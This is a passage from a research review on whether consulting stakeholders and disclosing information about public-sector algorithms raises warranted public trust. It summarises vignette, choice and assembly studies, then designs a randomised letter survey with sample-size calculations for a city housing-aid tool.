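The study does not establish that consultation wins over opponents by making the process look fair, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of consultation, not people's opinion of it. They warn that people who like a decision may simply judge the procedure more kindly. Based on their figures, this seems to explain much of the link between accepting the procedure and accepting the decision. The mixed committee raised citizens' procedure acceptance by about 0.17 before rounding, and each additional point of procedure acceptance went with 0.51 more decision acceptance. If the link were entirely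 causal, the committee should have raised decision acceptance by nearly 0.09 (0.17 × 0.51). The measured change was 0.00, and the true one is unlikely to be more than 0.04. The main analysis does not compare the five versions separately for right-wing citizens, so an effect limited to them is still possible.

### Trading involvement for accuracy

*The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* (König, Felfeli and colleagues, 2022) examines two automated systems, one that predicts burglaries for the police and one that predicts who will develop skin cancer. The first study recruited about 600 people and covered only policing, while the second recruited 2,661 and covered both systems. The samples were representative of the German population aged 18 to 74.

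When asked directly, people can say that accuracy, openness and involvement are all very important, but in a choice experiment they have to trade these off against each other. Each participant saw ten pairs of imaginary tools that varied in four ways, and chose one tool or neither from each pair.

| Feature | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder involvement | None | Developers ask stakeholders for their opinions | Developers ask stakeholders for their consent |
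| Transparency | Only the software company knows how the tool works | The organisation using it also knows in general terms | Independent experts test it thoroughly |
| Detection rate | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| Yearly cost per household | €6 | €12 | €18 |

The detection rate is the share of actual burglaries or cancers that the tool predicts. In the second study, some participants saw rates of 85%, 90% and 95% instead.

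From thousands of such choices, the researchers estimated how much each feature adds to a tool's appeal. If *a* and *b* are the total appeal of tools A and B, the model gives the share of people who would choose B over A as

1 ÷ (1 + e^(*a* − *b*))

In the first study, each extra percentage point of detection added about 0.15 to a tool's score. Letting the police see how the tool works added about 0.68, as much as 4.5 points of detection. Suppose the police understand tool A, which predicts 10% of burglaries, while only its maker understands tool B, which predicts 15%. Tool B gains 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 from its higher detection rate and tool A gains 0.68 from transparency, so 52% of people would choose B. If A predicted only 5%, B's share would rise to 70%.

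Stakeholder involvement also made people more likely to choose a tool, but it had less effect than transparency. In the second study, people valued transparency as much as correctly predicting about four more burglaries per hundred when prediction rates were low, and just over six more when they were high. They would therefore have given up involvement for a few more correct predictions per hundred burglaries. In the first study, people preferred a tool with neither involvement nor transparency to no tool, provided it predicted 10% of burglaries and cost €6.

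Asking stakeholders for consent was no more popular than asking for their opinions, and the experiment does not show why. The descriptions did not say what would happen if stakeholders refused, so participants may have assumed that stakeholders would agree. Or participants may not have wanted other people to have a veto. Christensen (2020), in *How citizens evaluate participatory processes*, found some support for this second explanation in a choice experiment with 1,050 Finns, although it was not about automated systems. The Finns preferred participation that was advisory, transparent and face to face, with expert advice and few meetings. A third possibility is that participants noticed only that stakeholders were consulted, not how. Participants treated transparency in much the same way, giving no more credit for thorough independent tests than for the user's general understanding of the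 tool.

For applicants on a housing panel, giving an opinion is very different from being able to stop a launch, but people who only read about the panel may not see the difference. An organisation that only wants public approval therefore has little incentive to give affected people a real share in the decision.

The experiment probably overstates how attractive accuracy would be in practice, because participants never saw a false alarm rate. A program that predicted a burglary on every street every day would detect 100% of burglaries but be useless. Participants might have given more weight to outside scrutiny if they had known how often the police would patrol the wrong streets or a clinic would alarm a healthy patient. The experiment also treats involvement and accuracy as separate features, although involvement can improve accuracy, as in the housing example, where the interpreter's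 report about foreign payslips makes the tool more accurate.

Participants were also poor judges of whether a tool was good enough. Those shown tools that detected 5% to 15% of cases were no more likely to reject them than those shown tools that detected 85% to 95%. They compared the two tools they were shown and had no fixed idea of an adequate rate. König and colleagues conclude that officials have considerable freedom to present a system as effective, so public approval is weak evidence that a system meets a safety limit.

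### Why surveys show more concern

*The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (Lin, Schwanke and colleagues, 2023) seems to point the other way. It surveyed 1,566 residents in April and May 2021 about algorithms that local government uses. Sixty-five per cent were concerned that the public would not be involved enough in creating and maintaining these tools, and 73% were concerned about "black boxes".

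Both results can be true, because the residents surveyed only had to agree with a statement that began "I am concerned", while the Germans had to give up predicted burglaries or detected cancers in exchange for involvement. The subject also matters, as 71% of the Allegheny residents approved of algorithms in transport but only 37% in criminal justice or social services. Non-white residents were two to three times as likely as white residents to strongly oppose their use. The respondents had volunteered for a research register, and about a fifth of those invited replied. The researchers weighted the answers to match the county's population, but this cannot correct for a greater interest in public affairs among volunteers.

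People can also like a system's results but dislike having no say in it. In a separate experiment on AI in taxation, welfare and policing, descriptions of efficiency gains raised people's trust but reduced their sense of control. If consultation matters to the wider public, this may be because it restores some of that sense of control. A question about trust alone would not measure that effect.

The survey also shows how few people a consultation is likely to reach. Only 8% of residents said they knew of any algorithm that the city or county used in its decisions. When they saw a list, about two-thirds recognised at least one, mostly because 52% had heard of smart traffic lights. Predictive policing came second with 29%, and awareness of the county's other tools, including its child-welfare screening tool, was much lower. By then the county had used the screening tool for more than four years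 and held six meetings about it.

A vignette study measures the effect on people who have just read about a consultation. Suppose a city's announcement had the full Belgian effect of 0.16 on everyone who noticed it, but only 8% of residents noticed it. Average procedure acceptance across the city would rise by 0.16 × 0.08, or about 0.01, which is too small for an ordinary opinion poll to detect.

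### When the project fails or the answer is no

Consultation might matter more when things go wrong, because people may forgive a government that listened. An experiment at a South Korean university tested this in 2018 with 86 students. They read about a town that turned unused land into a park, a project with no automated system. Some read that the town consulted citizens and civic groups and changed its plans in response, while others read a text that did not mention consultation. The project either finished on time and within budget, or was unfinished and well over budget after three years. The students answered 12 questions about how much they trusted the officials, and their average score was 2.8.

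| Consultation | Project failed | Project succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No | 0 (the starting point) | +0.75 |
| Yes | +0.29 | +1.19 |

Success raised trust much more than consultation did. Officials who consulted people and failed were less trusted than officials who consulted nobody and succeeded. But the study is too small, with about 21 students in each group, to show that consultation is useless after a failure. The true gain in trust could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to almost 0.7, and a gain at the top of that range would nearly make up for the failure.

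The students' overall trust followed performance, and in that sense it was warranted. The trust added by consultation is more worrying, because the study found no sign that it depended on whether the project succeeded. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but an organisation that reports higher trust after a consultation should first check whether a worse project would have gained as much.

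Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave people a stronger personal reason to care. They analysed answers from 579 American workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The workers read about an algorithm that would decide who received a qualification that leads to better-paid tasks. The researchers then told each worker that the algorithm had passed or failed them, but they had chosen the result at random, which they revealed at the end. They measured perceived fairness on a scale from 1 to 7.

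| What workers learned | Change in perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| They had failed, rather than passed | −1.04 |
| The algorithm made far more errors for some groups than for others | −0.40 |
| Computer scientists within the company built it, rather than a contractor | +0.13 |
| Computer scientists and other company staff built it, rather than a contractor | +0.20 |
| The company published details, rather than nothing | −0.15 |

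The last three differences are small enough to be due to chance. The development details together, including whether staff reviewed each decision, explained less than 1% of the variation in people's answers. This is only indirect evidence about consultation, because no version involved anyone from outside the company except the contractor. But it suggests that a rejected applicant will judge a system mainly by the rejection.

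Who built the system affected how workers reacted to evidence of bias. Some workers saw a table showing error rates of 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women, with even larger gaps between racial groups. The table lowered perceived fairness by about one point if a contractor had built the algorithm, but made almost no difference if the company had built it in-house, with or without other staff. The workers apparently excused a fault when they found the system's makers more acceptable. If news of a consultation had the same effect, it would make people less alert to real faults.

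Openness seems to have had the opposite effect. Evidence of bias lowered perceived fairness by about half a point more when the company published details of the algorithm than when it published nothing, which is a healthy reaction. The result only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers tested ten such combinations, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it.

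### Does disclosure make a process seem open?

To measure perceived transparency, researchers have to ask people how open a process seems. Most experiments instead vary how much an organisation discloses and then ask about something else, such as trust or fairness.

The results are mixed. Beyers and Arras review earlier experiments on political decisions and report that telling people how officials had reached a decision often had no effect on acceptance or trust, and sometimes had a negative one. Explaining the reasons for a policy worked better. Reasons may also help with automated decisions. In one set of experiments, people thought a public decision was fairer when the reasons given were specific to the person's case rather than abstract, and the effect was larger for automated decisions than for human ones. For the housing office, a refusal letter that explains which payslip caused the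 problem may improve perceived fairness more than a long document about the software.

*Algorithmic governance* (2025) compared how 842 senior Finnish officials and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens viewed automated decisions in child protection. The researchers randomly varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion a human had. More transparency and more human discretion each made the decisions seem more legitimate, with larger effects among officials. Officials who judge a disclosure by their own reaction may therefore overestimate its effect on the public.

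A pair of Belgian experiments found almost nothing. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, described three government projects, which would use AI to find potholes, detect tax fraud and follow crowds at events. Everyone also read that independent experts had raised questions about privacy and security. Some respondents then read about safeguards:

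- independent lawyers would supervise the projects
- the AI's decisions would always be fully explainable
- trained civil servants would check the results before making a final decision
- officials would study each project for discrimination

The safeguards barely changed people's trust in the projects, support for them or willingness to share data. Existing attitudes predicted people's answers much better. Those who worried about privacy or had experienced discrimination were consistently less trusting, and some wrote about their own dealings with government. One recalled losing benefits because a computer had switched two people's dates.

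Respondents had no way to check any of these promised safeguards. Published error rates or a response log might be more persuasive, but the experiments did not test either. In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues found that campaign groups judged new projects by past scandals and paid little attention to a project's own safeguards. The researchers suggest involving such groups directly, because people with a closer connection to a project may be more likely to trust it. They do not expect this to affect the general public immediately.

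Disclosure may build trust in companies more effectively than in governments. Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, varied five qualities of imaginary AI companies, including the reliability of their products and the quality of their data. Transparency and benevolence had the strongest effects on trust. This differs from the Belgian result, perhaps because people already have firm opinions of their government but none of an invented company.

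None of the experiments on consultation or development used perceived transparency as an outcome, and neither did the disclosure experiments.

| Study | About an automated system? | What the researchers varied | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyers and Arras | No | Whom the agency consulted | Procedure and decision acceptance |
| König and colleagues | Yes | Involvement, transparency, detection rate, cost | Choice between tools |
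| South Korean students | No | Consultation and success | Trust in officials |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes | Result, bias, development and disclosure | Perceived fairness |
| *Algorithmic governance* | Yes | Transparency and human discretion | Perceived legitimacy |
| Kleizen and colleagues | Yes | Promises of safeguards | Trust, support, willingness to share data |
| Prissé and colleagues | The companies that make them | Five qualities of a company | Trust in the company |

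The usual argument for consultation is that hearing about it may make people think a process is open, which may then make them trust the process. These studies do not test whether hearing about a consultation makes people think the process is open.

The wider research on attitudes to AI has a similar imbalance. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which nearly 60% relied on ordinary surveys and only 12.4% on survey experiments. The studies used the word "trust" more than 100 times each on average, though only about a tenth were specifically about trust.

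Two newer projects study more precise questions about consultation, though about regulation in general. Aizenberg and Rimkutė, in *Does diversity matter*, randomly vary who helps an EU agency write a rule (officials, elected representatives, professional stakeholders or citizens) and on what authority they speak, such as expertise or democratic representation. This could show whether the public prefers a panel of affected people or a panel of specialists. van Heerebeek and Bursens, in *A Double-Edged Sword*, use a Belgian survey to study whether the form, timing and diversity of involvement matter. They expect groups that speak for the wider public to be suspicious when regulators work closely with the firms they regulate. Both abstracts describe the designs but give no results.

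### Invented cases, short texts and low stakes

Vignettes simplify how people learn about government. Researchers invent cases so that existing opinions do not affect the answers, but the public usually hears about a real consultation from several sides. No one in the Belgian newspaper article complained that the agency had ignored its committee. In Amsterdam, the advisory council told the city to stop its welfare-fraud model and later withdrew from the project. A city that advertises a consultation risks having participants publicly disown it, and the experiments do not measure what happens when they do.

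Short texts can also distort the effect in both directions. Respondents read about the consultation because a researcher gave them the text, and they answer within minutes. Wang and colleagues required workers to answer questions about the algorithm correctly before continuing. Few people read a city's press release that carefully, so the experiments probably overstate the effect of a single announcement. But they cannot measure the effect of a reputation for listening that builds up over ten years.

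The objection that respondents have nothing at stake applies to only some of the studies. Belgian company leaders would have had to pay for new packaging, and consultation still changed their view of the procedure but had no detectable effect on their view of the ban. The American workers believed that the algorithm had judged them personally. In another field experiment, either an algorithm or a human employer hired more than 1,500 American online workers for paid tasks. Having an algorithm as a boss did not detectably change their support for AI in public policy, which suggests that experience of automated decisions does not necessarily alter people's general views.

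But losing rent support is much more serious than missing a qualification on a website. König and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people care more about transparency when an algorithm's decision harms them. Dong and colleagues found that welfare claimants differ from other people in how they weigh speed against errors. An applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects may be glad to read that the city consulted people like her, or she may be angry that consulting them did not prevent the mistake.

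## How taking part affects trust, and how to measure it

Someone who spends three hours discussing the housing-aid tool and trying it on her own payslips learns far more about it than someone who reads a letter. Her trust may therefore change more, and for better reasons. This expectation appears in some of the guidance that Kallina and colleagues examined, on the theory that people who see how developers work can make an informed decision about how far to trust the result, but few studies have tested whether this happens.

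### Building a food-donation algorithm

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes an early attempt, in which researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit. Shops and other donors called the nonprofit when they had food about to expire. Staff chose an organisation to receive the food, and volunteers delivered it. Staff often chose whoever was convenient, so 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and someone had to decide how the algorithm should weigh need against driving time.

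The 23 participants were nonprofit staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations. Everyone except the staff had answered an email to the nonprofit's contact list, and all but one were white. Nobody who ate the food took part. The nonprofit had no contact details for those people, who mostly did not know where the food came from, so the recipient organisations' employees spoke for them.

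The work had four steps.

1. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary organisations should get a donation. The pairs differed in things like poverty rate, travel time and weeks since the last donation, and software learned the person's priorities from the answers.
2. Participants wrote their own scoring rule for the same decision.
3. They compared the two models on 50 new pairs and kept the one that better represented their views.
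4. They saw how everyone's models voted together, tried the resulting tool and gave a final interview.

For each donation, every model ranks the possible recipients. With *m* recipients, the one ranked first gets *m* − 1 points, the second *m* − 2, and so on. The tool adds up the points from all the models and recommends the highest scorers, and a member of staff decides. Participants thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the nonprofit's staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors.

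Every participant told Lee and colleagues that the nonprofit's openness to several groups had increased their trust in both the algorithm and the nonprofit. Eight came to see the nonprofit more favourably, some because they had found the choices hard themselves. But one volunteer, who cared most about poverty and access to food, trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave these factors little weight, though she still trusted the algorithm.

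Participants gave different reasons for their opinions of the algorithm. A volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could help said he trusted it "wholeheartedly" after seeing the work behind his models and how they performed. One of his models had matched 90% of his answers on the new pairs. A donor thought the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. The volunteer's trust was at least partly warranted, because it would probably have been lower if his models had done badly. The donor might have thought a bad algorithm was fair too, since he was relying on his trust in the researchers.

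This algorithm deserved some trust because, on records of 1,760 past donations, it spread food more evenly than the staff had, sent more to poorer areas, and shortened the median trip from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. But the study is weak evidence that participation creates trust. It had no comparison group, and eight participants dropped out after the early sessions. The researchers who had built the algorithm also asked people how taking part had influenced their attitudes, which encourages polite answers. The algorithm was not yet in use.

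UT Austin's *Current Projects* describes work with an international food-rescue organisation to apply the method at a larger scale. Mushkani (2026), in *Voices in the Loop*, catalogued 131 participatory AI projects, of which 96 began in 2021 or later. People helped to define the problem in 85 of them but took part in training the model in only 16, so the Pittsburgh participants' involvement in training remains unusual.

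Additional projects have added little evidence about trust. In *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton reviewed 95 projects, including the one in Pittsburgh, and called the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". They also consider participation an expensive way to build trust, because what participants gain may reach the wider public only indirectly.

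### Losing a decision and hearing the other side

A randomised experiment can show whether participation itself changes trust. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) ran one with 181 Americans from the survey platform Prolific, described in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Participants voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic job applicants. To study what makes the losing side accept a result, the researchers then told participants that each decision had gone against them.

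The study varied two things independently. About half the participants had first given a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI system about their lives and opinions. About half saw a display of other people's predicted positions, where they could listen to extracts from those people's interviews. Those who saw the display listened for six minutes on average.

The table shows how the display affected people who had not given an interview. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary.

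| Outcome | Effect of the display | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | +0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the process | +0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | +0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling heard | +0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |
| Support for the policy | +0.10 | −0.07 to 0.28 |

Trust rose by only about 0.18 among people who had given an interview, 0.53 less than among those who had not. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and so took the defeat harder. The interview by itself made people feel more heard but did not clearly raise their trust. This raises a concern about ordinary consultation, in which people give their views and later learn the decision. Seeing other people's reasons seems to have raised trust more than being asked for their own views.

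The experiment also shows how easily trust in a process can diverge from its quality. In follow-up conversations, one participant who had not seen the display complained, correctly, that the system was "rigged". The researchers had fixed every result in advance and selected the people in the display so that their average opinion matched the result. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means the display raised trust in a process that no participant could have influenced.

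Unlike a safety consultation, this experiment dealt mainly with proposals about values, and personal experience can't prove that a minimum wage is too high. In a safety consultation, an interpreter's report that the tool misreads wages can be checked against payslips and can lead to a repair. The experiment's AI system collected and displayed opinions, nobody was assessing its safety, and the decisions were imaginary. For the housing office, the results are most relevant to explaining the city council's vote to use the tool, since applicants who opposed it might accept the decision more readily after hearing from applicants who wanted shorter waits.

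### Citizens' assemblies

Studies of real citizens' assemblies, in which residents discuss a public question and advise the government, have found different effects on trust. In *The Impact of Citizens’ Assemblies on Democratic Resilience*, Heike Klüver, Tim Wappenhans and colleagues compared 435 Germans who attended assemblies with 2,748 others from the same electoral districts. Participants came to trust politics more. According to the Berlin University Alliance, they had spent a weekend with their own member of parliament in groups of around 25.

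*The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* found that participants in Lisbon's two-day citizens' assembly became more confident that government responds to citizens, but found no evidence that they trusted institutions more. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies*, which covers the same assembly, also reports this increase in confidence, along with better knowledge of the issues discussed. In *A citizens’ assembly can build trust*, a researcher who studied a local German assembly of 30 people said there was "no simple answer" on whether assemblies restore trust in democracy, but that many participants find the resulting decisions fairer.

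None of these assemblies was about an automated system. The closest study, *Rebuilding Trust?* by Kim, Dale and Tsoir, examines whether taking part in a Meta-sponsored forum of 1,500 people on AI chatbots changed participants' trust in each other and in Meta, but its abstract gives no result.

Participants in a citizens' assembly may trust officials less than before if the officials ignore their advice. *Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2024) points out that earlier studies had not considered the damage when governments don't follow an assembly's recommendations. By contrast, Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Do Citizens' Assemblies Really Strengthen the Resilience of Democracy?* argues that there is "little to lose" from such assemblies, partly because they only advise.

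Studies that measured a fall in trust among participants are hard to find, so the evidence is mostly individual cases. Amsterdam's Participation Council stopped taking part after the city carried on with its welfare-fraud model against the council's advice. One person interviewed by Fulay and colleagues' AI system said that if a proposal failed, "I wouldn't feel that I was heard." These cases make a loss of trust plausible but don't show how often it happens or how large it is.

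### Who volunteers

A city that surveys participants after a consultation will learn how much they trust the tool, but not whether the consultation affected that trust. Participants choose whether to attend, which researchers call self-selection. People who already trust the city may be more willing to come, or the volunteers may be people whom the city has wronged and who want to complain.

Disslbacher, Haselmayer and colleagues (2025) studied an Austrian assembly on wealth inequality, comparing participants with people who had volunteered but not been selected, and with a sample of the population. Taking part substantially improved people's knowledge of how wealth is distributed but had no measurable effect on their sense of political influence or their wider civic engagement.

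If a lottery decides which volunteers take part, comparing the same three groups can distinguish between the two explanations. The table gives invented scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for trust in the housing-aid tool.

| Group | If trusting people volunteer | If angry people volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of applicants | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Volunteers who lost the lottery | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers who took part | 5.0 | 3.5 |

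In the middle column, participants' trust is one point higher than the average applicant's, but the consultation raised it by only 0.2. In the right-hand column, their trust is half a point lower than the average applicant's, although the consultation raised it by 0.5.

When most people decline a random invitation, those who take part are still self-selected. If the city invites 200 applicants and 24 accept, comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not would avoid this bias, but only 12% of the invited group would have taken part. Even if taking part raised trust by half a point, the invited group's average would rise by only 0.06 points.

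Surveying the same people before and after avoids some of this. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, notes that much of the evidence for short-run effects on participants comes from surveys taken just before and after the event. Without a comparison group, though, researchers cannot rule out that other news changed people's minds, or that participants answered favorably to please the organizers.

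The housing office will struggle to measure how taking part affects participants' trust. If 60 people volunteered for 24 places, comparing the 24 who took part with the 36 who missed out would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations or more, which is slightly larger than the biggest gain in trust that Fulay and colleagues found. The office should still interview participants about why their trust changed, but it can get better numbers from the thousands of applicants who never attend a session.

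### A survey for the housing office

Suppose the city has fixed the tool's fault in handling foreign payslips, and the tool now wrongly recommends refusal 40 times a year. The city randomly assigns each new applicant one of three letters.

| Letter | Contents |
|---|---|
| Summary | The safety summary, plus neutral information such as opening hours |
| Notice | The safety summary, plus a statement that the city consulted applicants, interpreters and advice workers |
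| Changes | The safety summary, the same statement, and what the consultation changed |

The summary must be identical in all three letters. It should give the current error rate overall and for each group, mention the payslip repair, and explain how to appeal or ask for a caseworker. If only the changes letter mentioned the repair, its readers might trust the tool more just because they had learned it was safer. The changes letter should add only that an interpreter found the fault, and one concern the city rejected, with its reason. The city can take both from its response log. The letters should be about the same length, and the summary letter should not say that the city consulted nobody, which would be false and could itself provoke a reaction.

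Comparing the notice and summary letters shows the effect of hearing that a consultation took place. Comparing the changes and notice letters shows the effect of learning what resulted from it.

People should take the survey before they know whether they will get aid, because that result could affect their answers more than anything in the letter. A body outside the housing office should run the survey, offer it by phone and in each applicant's language, and promise that caseworkers will not see the answers. The survey could ask the questions in the table below, with answers from 1 to 7 except where the table lists another format.

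| Outcome | Questions |
|---|---|
| Perceived transparency | How open has the city been about how it decided to use the tool? How easily could you find out what mistakes the tool makes? |
| Procedure acceptance | How fair was the way the city made this decision? How appropriate was it? |
| Decision acceptance | Whatever you think of how the city decided, how acceptable is it that the city uses the tool? |
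| Trust | How confident are you that the tool would read your payslips correctly? If you qualify for aid, how confident are you that it would not recommend refusal? |
| Reliance | Do you want a caseworker to decide your application without the tool? (Yes or no) |
| Understanding | Out of 1,000 applications, about how many does the tool wrongly recommend for refusal? Did the letter say that the city had consulted applicants? (Choose an answer) |

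The questions on procedure resemble those in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, a Korean study by Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026). They asked people to judge by their own standards whether a decision process was "legitimate", "fair" and "appropriate". The housing office could leave out "legitimate" because it may be hard to translate consistently.

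The questions on trust name a specific task, as Jacovi and colleagues' definition of trust requires. Researchers often ask broader questions. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), for example, uses the question "How much do you trust the AI system?"

The same study also measured trust through behaviour. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and decided how many to send to an AI system. The researchers tripled whatever they sent, and the AI chose how much to return. The number of points sent measured trust because participants could lose them. The question about a caseworker also gives people a choice with real consequences, provided the city honours each request. The measure is imperfect because some people will choose a caseworker for human contact, and others will choose the tool for speed.

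The questions on understanding should come last, so that they do not draw attention to the consultation before people have given their opinions. The main analysis should include everyone who answers the survey, even people who get these questions wrong. The changes letter is more detailed and might confuse more readers, so dropping those readers would make the groups no longer comparable. If only a third of people notice that a consultation took place, the city will know that its letter does not work.

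### How many replies the city needs

The number of replies needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d*. The numerator is 2 × 2.8² = 15.68.

- For *d* = 0.2, *n* = 15.68 ÷ 0.04 = 392.
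- For *d* = 0.4, *n* = 15.68 ÷ 0.16 = 98.

If answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, these are differences of 0.3 and 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. Reading a paragraph in a letter will probably have a much weaker effect than hearing other people speak for six minutes, so the city should plan for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. That requires three groups of 392, or 1,176 replies. If one person in five replies, the city must send 5,880 letters, which would take about two months of applications.

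Because the city is making two comparisons, it should allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each, which changes 1.96 to 2.24 and increases *n* to about 475. It will also want separate results for applicants who need an interpreter, which requires more replies. Even if the city wrote to all 4,000 of these applicants over a year and one in five replied, each group would have about 267 people, enough to detect a difference of 0.24. Before sending any letters, the city should write down which comparisons it will make and which outcome matters most, because with six outcomes and several groups of applicants, it could otherwise find a flattering result somewhere.

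### Testing whether the trust is warranted

The three letters describe the same tool, so they cannot show whether people would trust a worse tool less. To test this, the city could recruit residents who aren't applicants and tell them the tool is imaginary, since it can't send applicants a false safety record. Some would read that the tool wrongly refuses 40 people a year, and others that it wrongly refuses 400. Half of each group would also read that the city had consulted applicants.

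These invented scores show three ways in which the consultation might affect readers.

| What people read | Trust at 40 errors | Trust at 400 errors | Fall in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about consultation | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Consultation, if it adds the same trust to both | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Consultation, if it makes people less alert | 5.3 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Consultation, if it makes people more alert | 5.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 |

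A city that tested only the good tool would see trust rise from 5.0 to 5.3 in all three cases, so it could not tell the cases apart. The third row should worry the city most, because people who read about the consultation hardly react to a tenfold increase in errors. In the second row, people still react to the record, but the extra 0.3 points have nothing to do with safety. Consultation helps people distinguish a safe tool from an unsafe one only in the last row.

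This test needs more people because it compares two differences, each with its own random error. Each of the four groups needs 4 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² people, or 784 to detect a change of 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a change as large as the one in the third row would take only about 110 per group.

The city can run a gentler version with real applicants by giving everyone one favourable and one unfavourable finding, both true. Suppose its tests show that the tool misreads one in 1,000 scanned payslips but one in 50 photographed ones. The survey could ask how much people trust the tool with each kind of payslip. Those who understood the findings should trust it less with photographs. If the difference in trust is smaller among readers of the changes letter, the account of the consultation may have distracted them from the unfavourable finding.

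Even warranted trust in this sense depends on the accuracy of the city's figures. If the assessors missed a fault and reported 40 wrongful refusals when the true number was 400, applicants would base their trust on the wrong number, and every survey result could still look good. A better assessment would have found and published the fault, and probably lowered trust. To check whether its assessment missed a fault, the city needs evidence from outside the survey, such as caseworkers' blind second decisions on a sample of refused applications.
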